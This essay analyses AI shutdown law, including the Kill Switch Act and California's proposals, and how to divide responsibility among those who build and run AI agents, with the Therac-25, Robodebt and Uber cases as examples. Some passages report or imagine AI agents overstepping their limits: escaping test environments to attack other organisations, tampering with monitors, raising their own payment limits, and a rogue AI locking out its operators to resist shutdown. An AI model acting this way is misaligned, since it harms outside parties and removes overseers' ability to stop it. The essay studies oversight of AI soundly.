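A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity data, tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review and report to Congress. Preserving the records is valuable because a company rushing to restore service could otherwise destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

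The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. That is sensible, because otherwise a company could suspend a shutdown just by objecting. But the Secretary reviews their own decision and has five days to do it, and if they don't respond, the request is denied. An order could therefore last a week before anyone outside the executive branch examines it. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't provide compensation if the order turns out to be a mistake.

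Fines run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which includes disobeying an order. A fine of $20 million a day would ruin the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

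One clause could undermine the whole arrangement because it excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary orders a shutdown and the developer's stop control fails, the developer could call that a technical defect, repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. The bill should exclude emergency orders from this clause and require drills so that companies discover such defects earlier.

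### The two cases the bill was meant to fix

Lieu's office named the Hugging Face break-in and the June export order as problems the bill addresses, but it is doubtful whether the text covers either.

Covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is reasonable because testers deliberately provoke models into trying to escape or deceive, and a developer that had to report every success as an emergency might test less. But it could also leave out a real break-in that begins in a test, as the one at Hugging Face did.

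OpenAI could therefore argue that its agents were still taking part in structured testing when they broke in. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. That reply is strong if the test was red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it does not require such a test to stay in a controlled environment. OpenAI might add that the agents were pursuing the goal it had set them, though by means it had not foreseen, which would weaken the claim that this was a loss-of-control scenario.

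A court might well side with the department, given the sponsors' stated aims. Settling the question in advance would still be better, since the problem goes beyond one company. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes several incidents in which agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations. Congress could exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment and affects only systems whose owners agreed to the test.

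Even with that change, the Secretary would have needed to know whom to order, and OpenAI itself did not know for four days. The 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because it starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

The June case meets the bill's conditions even less well. By the government's own account, a tester had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail. No attack had taken place, and the demonstration was arguably a structured test. The bill lets the Secretary act only after a covered incident "has occurred", so it would probably not have allowed an order against Fable.

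Lawmakers could instead let officials act on an imminent danger. Anthropic has reportedly shown Congress a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics say the draft lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics could make the same complaint about any threshold based on a number of deaths, including the ten deaths in the Kill Switch Act. Without a number, though, officials would have to rely on phrases such as "serious and immediate danger", and the company and the government would have disagreed about those phrases in June too.

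Waiting for an incident before ordering a shutdown is safer when the early signs are harmless and visible, as when a model tampers with its monitor, but much riskier when the first incident could be the release of a disease. A law could allow orders based on either an incident or a prediction, with a shorter time limit for those based only on a prediction.

### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement two years earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The timing matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The bill would also have required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according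 to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on whether it would be feasible and effective to require a kill switch and have an independent organisation continually check that it works. The order itself did not require anyone to build one.

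The agency consulted four outside experts, and the governor published the report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days.

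If the state waits for a company to refuse, the people who know the system best get the chance to choose the narrowest stop. A refusal is also easier to establish than a loss of control over a model, but it does not show that the state is right. Anthropic refused in June because it thought the danger was minor, so a state with this power would still have needed a way to judge the evidence. The request also needs a short deadline, perhaps thirty minutes, or a company could delay by promising an answer.

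The recommendation on demonstrating a shutdown addresses a weakness in the federal bill if the inspectors are independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The report suggests that state officials might assign the auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

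### The case against a shutdown power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it unclear who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and what would justify it. The complaint about justification is the strongest, because the Kill Switch Act has broad triggers and no standard of proof. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the same criticism of later proposals from California and Congress. The complaint about who decides is unfair if applied to the Kill Switch Act alone, because the Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security.

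The proposals would give power over AI models to different authorities. California wants its own officials to have the power to order shutdowns. A draft under negotiation in the Senate in September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A third bill, Senator Warner's, would have the National Security Agency review models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If several of these passed, a developer could receive one order to shut a model down and another to keep it running for investigators. Someone would have to decide in advance which order prevails.

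A shutdown can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital may depend on a model without knowing it, because a supplier used the model to build the hospital's scheduling software. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to notify its users "to the extent practicable" after an order arrives, which may be too late for a night shift with no paper charts. An official who knows which essential services use a model can at least order a narrower shutdown.

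The law professor Derek Bambauer and his co-author Thinh Nguyen go further in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), calling the bill bad policy inspired by science fiction. They imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. The developer could not obey a shutdown order in that case, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over the data centre or the electricity company. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to such a system quickly, and that current proposals concentrate on who should decide, with too little on how to carry out the decision.

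These are stronger reasons to write a better law than to have none, because the government ordered a cutoff in June without a law designed for it. The result was an unclear standard, an overbroad stop and no defined process, much the same faults critics find in the bill.

Britain's government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in that headline goes on to specify superintelligences "created in the US", which points to a limit on any national switch. British officials could order a data centre in Britain to stop running a model, or block access to it from Britain, but they could not halt the same model in Virginia. A national switch would still have some use, because blocking access could protect British hospitals and banks from a faulty service.

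On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. During its 2027 G20 presidency, Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A country can doubt that its own shutdown switch would work and still want a shared rule. But a promise of permanent human control means little until someone has the authority and the means to stop a system.

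None of the new shutdown powers proposed in 2026 is law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Commerce Department's June letter | Full access to the models returned on 1 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, but requires no kill switch |
| California's recommendations | No bill yet; legislators can propose one from 7 December |
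| Federal SAFE AI Act | An outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs released on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) |
| British kill switch | Rejected by the government |

### A model order

Suppose a country has given its AI safety office the power to order brief shutdowns. A fictional developer, Larkfield, runs a model that powers purchasing agents at 2,600 companies and bed-planning software at 31 hospitals. At 01:10 on a Tuesday, two banks report that agents at 14 companies have raised their own payment limits and sent £3.1 million to accounts opened that week. Larkfield's engineer confirms the changes but cannot explain them. The office asks Larkfield to suspend payments, but its managers refuse to do so until they have found the fault. At 02:05 the duty officer signs this order.

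| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ordered by | The duty officer of the AI safety office |
| Addressed to | Larkfield's director on call, with a copy to the data centre, which must act if Larkfield has not done so by 02:35 |
| Incident | Purchasing agents raised their own payment limits without permission |
| Evidence | Reports from two banks and Larkfield's permission logs; cause unknown |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable suspicion, which is enough for 12 hours |
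| What stops | The model's access to payment tools at all 2,600 companies, by 02:20 |
| What keeps running | Everything else, including the hospital software, which cannot make payments |
| If that fails | Suspend all purchasing agents, and shut down the whole model only once the hospitals confirm they are using their fallback |
| Who gets a warning | The hospitals by phone now, in case the stop has to widen; the companies by text message by 02:30 |
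| Records to keep | The model's weights, and all logs and instructions from the past seven days |
| Proof of compliance | The banks confirm that no agent has sent money since 02:20; Larkfield's word is not enough |
| Expiry | 14:20 the same day, unless a judge finds strong evidence for an extension |
| Review | A judge hears Larkfield at 10:00, and the stop continues until the judge rules |
| Cost of a mistake | A public fund pays the companies' direct losses; Larkfield bears its own unless the office lacked reasonable grounds |
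| Restart | The office's director signs after Larkfield has identified the cause and repeated the failure safely on a test copy |

The officer can defend the decision with simple arithmetic. If making payments by hand for 12 hours costs each company £400, the order costs about £1 million in total. If the agents might otherwise send another £10 million to the new accounts by the afternoon, the order is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above about 10%. Two banks' reports and the developer's logs indicate a far higher chance. The same evidence would not justify shutting down the whole model at 02:05, because that would take the bed-planning software away from 31 hospitals without making payments any safer.

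## Dividing responsibility before deployment

Larkfield runs the model behind the purchasing agents, but other firms connected those agents to bank accounts, and the 2,600 companies set their own payment limits. When £3.1 million disappears, each party can blame the others. It is much easier to agree on who must do what before anyone switches the agents on, when nobody is trying to avoid blame for a loss.

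### Three safeguards and a shared fault

Suppose three firms each supply a safeguard for the wholesaler's payment agent. One firm's filter looks for invoices that don't fit the supplier's record. Another firm's software checks the bank details against that record. The third firm rings the supplier before a large payment leaves. Each safeguard misses one false invoice in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that a false invoice gets past all three is

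0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand.

But all three firms use the same supplier record. If a fraudster changes it, the filter finds nothing odd, the bank details match, and the third firm rings the fraudster. Suppose this happens with one false invoice in fifty. Each safeguard still misses one in ten overall, so it must miss about 8.2% of the others. The chance that all three fail is now

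0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about one in 49, which is twenty times higher.

No firm can discover this by testing its own safeguard, because it sees a one-in-ten miss rate either way. Improving one safeguard also helps little. If one firm halved its misses on the other invoices, the overall risk would fall by only about 1%. Protecting the supplier record matters most, but none of the three firms is responsible for it.

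After a loss, each firm can truthfully say that its own failure would have been harmless if either of the others had done its job. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He thought both usual answers distorted the idea of responsibility. Holding the person at the top responsible may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, and holding the whole organisation responsible treats careless and careful managers alike.

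Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they knew and what choice they had. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses excuses that make such judgments harder. An official may say that someone else would have done the same thing. If that excuses one official, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. An executive may say they did not know what a particular team did. Thompson replies that, for the executive to be responsible, they needed only to know that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when staff are under pressure to work fast.

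Even so, Thompson accepts that the harm can be far greater than the individual faults added together. The three firms' misses were ordinary, and most of the risk came from how someone had combined the safeguards. He therefore proposes giving named people the job of monitoring and correcting an organisation's structure. If they neglect that job, others will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster.

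In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. A second is the belief that bugs are unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss errors. A third is blaming the computer, as when a bank employee tells a customer that "the system" refused the loan. The fourth is that software companies claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability for what their products do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that Nissenbaum was concerned with who must answer for harm, which is a wider question than who must legally pay.

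Any large program contains bugs, so the excuse about them is partly fair. But a developer who knows this has a reason to test the program, add safeguards that don't depend on it, and take complaints seriously. The maker of the Therac-25 did too little of all three.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died of complications. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

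The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented this. The manufacturer, AECL, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines.

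The Therac-20's software turned out to contain one of the same faults, but on that machine the fault only blew fuses. The older machine's good record was therefore evidence that its interlocks worked, but little evidence that its software was safe. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 did not consider programming errors.

In June 1985 a patient in Georgia told the technician that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, had burned her. The technician said that was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused the injury, and AECL said no. After an overdose in Ontario in July, the company could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch was to blame, changed the design, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury that winter, AECL replied that the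 machine could not have caused it and said the company knew of no similar cases.

In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an overdose while the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but a separate engineering firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into use, and within days it gave another patient a fatal overdose and displayed the same message. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out for themselves that the fault appeared when an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. AECL's engineers had missed it because they typed too slowly to trigger it.

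Each party had part of the picture:

- The hospitals saw their own patients' injuries but generally did not know about the others. Their operators had grown used to unexplained error messages, around forty on some days, and to pressing a key to carry on.
- AECL heard from several hospitals and could have connected the reports, but it was also the party with the strongest reason to believe that the machine was safe.
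- The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, could demand repairs. But the law required manufacturers to report injuries and did not require hospitals to do so, so the regulator depended on AECL to tell it that anything was wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in May 1986. Hospitals kept using it while its manufacturer, AECL, worked on a permanent remedy, and in January 1987 a different software fault caused a fatal overdose to another patient in Yakima. AECL eventually added hardware protection that worked independently of the software.

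Nobody independent of the manufacturer was responsible for collecting reports from every hospital. Thompson thinks that anyone who oversees an organisation's structure should be independent and knowledgeable, but he warns that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most usually learned it from the inside. AECL had most of the knowledge but was not independent. Requiring hospitals to report injuries directly to the regulator, which was independent, would have given it more of that knowledge. The United States introduced such a requirement in 1990.

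### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme divided responsibility in much the same way, within a government. From 2015 to 2019, it used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software compared the income recipients had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax office records. When it lacked details of when someone had earned the money, it often assumed equal earnings every fortnight.

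Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to earn A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming to have no income. The government then demanded money back unless she could prove she hadn't earned it in those fortnights, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. According to a 2021 court settlement, the government unlawfully demanded more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

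In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that the warnings had been scattered across government. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had received internal legal advice in 2014 that the method was unlawful. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and the tax office supplied the annual totals. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that individual debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt never heard of the rulings. The Ombudsman also investigated, but the commission found that officials had misled his office.

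The tax office's figures were correct, and the software did the calculation its designers intended. The harm came from using an annual total to work out fortnightly figures. When one department is responsible for the data, another for the software and a third party for complaints, someone needs the job of checking that the combination is lawful and the power to stop it if it isn't.

Although many people were involved, the commission made findings against named ministers and senior officials, and referred some people for further investigation in a sealed chapter. Thompson contrasts this kind of inquiry with the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which decided not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that if the report had criticised a single official by name, the newspapers would have written about nothing else. Thompson finds this reasoning understandable,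 but thinks a report that leaves out individuals is a poorer guide for their successors.

### Whether learning machines leave a gap

Robodebt and the Therac-25 followed fixed rules, and investigators found people who knew about the danger or should have known. Some philosophers think that learning machines create a different problem, a true responsibility gap, in which even a complete investigation would find nobody who deserved blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* contrasts this with the case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its doors open. Several people were to blame for that disaster, but it was hard to work out who was to blame for what.

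The argument for a gap has five steps:

1. People deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over what a learning machine does in a particular case.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So when it does harm, there may be nobody to blame.
5. That is a serious moral problem.

Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine partly programs itself from data, people lose control of it before anyone uses it, and its makers often cannot predict what it will do. He concluded that society must either give up these machines or accept harms that its usual ways of assigning responsibility cannot deal with.

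Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose unexpected targets, and the officer who sent it did not choose this one. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

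Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept much of this but think it treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps. The first is in blame. The second is in the duty to explain one's actions to other people, and the third is in the duty to explain them to the public. The fourth is in what they call active responsibility, where the people who build and use a system don't realise that preventing its harms is their job. Before deployment, an organisation can do more about the fourth gap than about the others, and closing it makes the others less likely.

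*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* disputes the first step. In its example, a driver with epilepsy is responsible for a crash he causes during a seizure, even though he had no control at the time, because he knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible if it kills civilians, because that kind of accident is foreseeable even if nobody could predict when or where it would happen.

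Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object to arguments of this kind with the example of a traveller who knows that criminals might rob him on holiday but isn't responsible if they do. The example is weakened by the fact that the traveller risks only himself and the robbers make their own choice, while the driver endangers other people. But it still shows that knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone responsible for the harm. The person must also have had no right to impose that risk on others, which depends on how likely the harm was and what precautions the person took.

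In their own answer, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also reject the first step, but for a different reason. They argue that a machine has no right to act freely, so it can act only on a right borrowed from its user, meaning whoever uses it to pursue their own goals. The user therefore accepts responsibility before the machine acts, and that responsibility doesn't depend on control at the moment of harm. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect this to push companies indirectly towards making safer machines. But their answer would also make the wholesaler responsible for faults in a language model that only the model's developer could have found.

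Others deny that a gap would matter much. In Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's summary, Peter Königs argues that it is unclear when gaps occur and why they would be morally important, which mainly challenges the fifth step. Daniel Tigard argues that people's practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology, so the fourth step doesn't follow. According to the Cambridge chapter, engineers can often prevent a repetition by repairing the system, without punishing anyone, and a funeral can honour a victim's worth without a culprit. These are fair points about punishment, but they offer less to a family that wants to know why the machine was in use at all.

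### Too many people to ask

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks AI creates an abundance of responsible people. He disputes the first step by separating responsibility from blame. Like Duff, he holds that people may have to answer for a harm even if they did nothing wrong. It is enough that they helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him.

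Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that skids in fog. Carol's software sped up because it mistook a brief gap in the fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, had fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. Neither the speed nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan contributed differently, and one may have a stronger duty to answer than the other, but both must answer. The three firms in the invoice example must answer too. Each can truthfully say that the harm also needed the others, but this describes how the firm was involved and does not excuse it.

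In practice, nobody can question every engineer, tester, regulator and user, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that a suitably placed person can solve this by volunteering in advance to answer for the system. Others could then hold them to it without treating them unfairly.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that there may be nobody to blame, but argues that someone still owes the victims something. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents should apologise, check for burns and help to clean up. Scolding the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would not be enough. Goetze calls the parents' position moral entanglement, because it is unclear where their influence ends and the child's own conduct begins.

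Developers are similarly entangled with their systems. They choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when training is finished. If an autonomous drone kills a child, Goetze thinks its developers, and the soldiers and politicians behind its use, should apologise, offer compensation where possible, explain what happened, and change the system or perhaps stop making such weapons.

Goetze holds that the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. This has the awkward result that an engineer who takes pride in the work would owe victims more than a colleague who sees it as just a job. An organisation can avoid this by attaching the duty to a post, however the holder feels about the work.

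Gaps in blame probably exist, since a machine can do harm that no careful person would have foreseen. They are likely to be rarer than Matthias feared, because the broad kind of harm is usually foreseeable. A wholesaler does not need to settle this question to decide in advance who will explain a loss and who will repair the damage. Both can do so before anyone is found to be at fault.

### Who, for what and in which sense

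Porter and colleagues rewrite vague claims about responsibility in a fixed form, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and then specify the sense of "responsible". "The developer is responsible for the agent" becomes a claim that somebody can check, such as "the developer has a duty to warn the wholesaler before changing the model".

They demonstrate their method on an invented collision at sea. A person on shore is steering a crewless ship when the connection fails. The ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system, but salt covers its cameras and the system cannot identify a vessel ahead. The ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die.

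The method starts with one outcome, here the deaths, and works back through everything that contributed to it, including the lost connection, the dirty cameras, the system's failure to identify the other ship, and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install. It then records who had a duty concerning each of these factors. Legal liability and blame come last because both depend on what contributed to the deaths and who had which duties.

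Going through the steps in order protects the person on shore from being blamed for not steering the ship away when the connection had failed and they couldn't. They might still have been able to warn the other crew by radio. If nobody had given them that duty, an investigator has found a gap in the plan, and the owner of the next ship can add the duty before it sails.

Porter and colleagues also say that a fair duty should be clear, suit the circumstances, not conflict with the person's other duties, and be achievable with their abilities and support. They give the example of an engineer who must deliver a product on time and make sure it is safe. If there isn't time for both, the employer has created the conflict and should resolve it.

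### A responsibility table for the payment agent

The firm that built the wholesaler's payment agent is an integrator, which connects another company's language model to the customer's software. The agent therefore involves four parties: the model developer, the integrator, the wholesaler as deployer, and the clerk as user.

The wholesaler can assign three of the five senses of responsibility in advance, namely the duties to prevent harm, explain it and pay for it. It cannot assign the other two, causing harm and being to blame for it, because those depend on what people later do. The agent is not in the column of names because a machine can have tasks but not duties. If the agent's task is to detect duplicate invoices, a person needs the duty to make sure it does.

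| Responsible for | Who | Sense | Power they have at first | Change before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the model resist instructions hidden in invoices | Model developer | Duty | Can retrain the model but never sees the invoices that fool it | Integrator sends failed cases within two days |
| Warning of changes to the model | Model developer | Duty | Enough | 30 days' notice, with the old version still available |
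| Holding payments to new accounts | Integrator | Duty | Enough, since it controls the payment program | None |
| Setting the payment limit | Finance manager | Duty | Can set it but has not seen the agent's error rate | Integrator supplies its test results |
| Ringing suppliers about new bank details | Clerk | Duty | Can block payments but has 60 ten-minute calls to make each day | At most 30 calls a day; other payments wait |
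| Finding faults that several safeguards share | Nobody | Duty | None | Operations director takes this on, with a right to inspect each firm's design |
| Stopping the agent at night | Engineer on call | Duty | Enough | None |
| Explaining a loss to suppliers and owners | Finance director | Explanation | Integrator deletes its logs after a week | Wholesaler keeps its own copy for a year |
| Covering a loss at first | Wholesaler | Compensation | Insurance pays only £20,000 per loss | Cover rises to the £50,000 payment limit |

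Most of the problems appear in the column on power. The clerk's calls would take ten hours a day, so she would have to skip some, and the wholesaler could then blame her if a skipped call turned out to matter. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, describe a reviewer in this position as "formally responsible but practically powerless". They say an organisation must give reviewers time, criteria, access to evidence, training and the authority to reject an output. Without these, the clerk is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

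Koch and Wellbrock offer their own sample table for smaller companies. The manager of the business process answers for the choice of task and the quality of the results, the IT owner for the connections between systems, and the security owner for the agent's permissions. The table is a sensible starting point, though they have not tested it in real companies. Its main limitation is that it places every accountable role inside the company and lists the supplier only as someone to consult. The wholesaler cannot retrain the model, so its table needs entries for outside firms. Its contracts need to repeat those entries, because the table imposes no duties on a model developer that has not agreed to it.

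A small customer may not be able to get such terms from a large model developer. If the developer refuses to give notice of changes, the wholesaler should assign the duty of detecting them to someone else. It could ask the integrator to run a fixed set of test invoices every morning and hold all payments if the results change. If the integrator can't do that either, the wholesaler should reduce what the agent may do until someone has the power to carry out each remaining duty.

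Checking the other criteria reveals problems that the column on power doesn't show. An entry saying that the clerk "monitors the agent" would fail on clarity because it doesn't tell her what to do. "Rings the supplier on a number from the signed contract" does, and it keeps her from relying on the supplier record, which a fraudster may have changed. The finance manager has the power to lower the payment limit, but her duties conflict if her bonus depends on paying invoices quickly. The wholesaler could remove that part of the bonus or give the decision to someone else.

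The finance director's entry follows Kiener's suggestion that someone should volunteer to answer for a loss. She can do this without having caused the loss or understanding the model, but she needs the other parties to answer her questions. The contracts should therefore give each of them a deadline, perhaps five working days. A supplier who lost money can then call her instead of being referred back and forth among four organisations.

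### Checking the table with the people in it

A table can look complete even when the people named in it understand it differently. Before launch, the wholesaler can spend an afternoon describing the £48,000 invoice to each of them separately and asking what they would do, what they would expect others to do, and when. Suppose the integrator says that the clerk will notice the changed bank details, while the clerk says that the software checks them. The wholesaler then knows that each has assumed the other is the safeguard.

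The exercise should include a case in which several safeguards fail together, such as when a fraudster changes the supplier record. It should also include a warning split across several reports. One supplier complains to the clerk, another to the integrator, and the model developer hears about a similar fraud at a different company. If the three reports never reach the same person, the wholesaler has the Therac-25's problem on a smaller scale. The operations director should receive all of them, including complaints that a software vendor has already dismissed.

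The operations director also needs enough independence to act on what she learns. If she chose the agent, or reports to the person who did, she has a reason to treat each complaint as an isolated case. The wholesaler could let her report directly to the board and have an outsider review the table once a year. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by involving more people.

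The table goes out of date whenever the arrangement changes. If the integrator switches to another company's model, the entries for the old developer no longer bind anyone. If the engineer on call leaves, nobody may answer the phone number listed for stopping the agent. Each entry should therefore name a post, the person who holds it and a deputy, and the wholesaler should not let the agent run while any entry is empty.

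## Finding who answers after harm

A responsibility table records who was supposed to do what, but after a loss, investigators have to find out what people actually did. The easiest person to find is usually the one who was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that an operator who had little control over what a machine did can absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish adds that this arrangement may be accidental or intentional.

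Uber's fatal crash in Arizona is a demanding test of the idea, because the operator did something seriously wrong.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo converted by Uber into a self-driving test car was driving itself through Tempe with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. It hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and camera footage.

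| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of its path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still out of its path | Still looking down |
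| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any emergency response | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

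The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. So although it detected her early enough, it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that full braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph.

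The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies set it up this way because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching off this protection without fully replacing it had made the tests more dangerous.

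### The operator's fault and the company's

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route and let her report unusual events, but it recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot above the brake.

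The operator also had time to act. The car first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, on a lit road with nothing blocking the view. It could stop in about 70 feet, so an attentive operator had a little over four seconds to start braking. Drivers in the takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled needed an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

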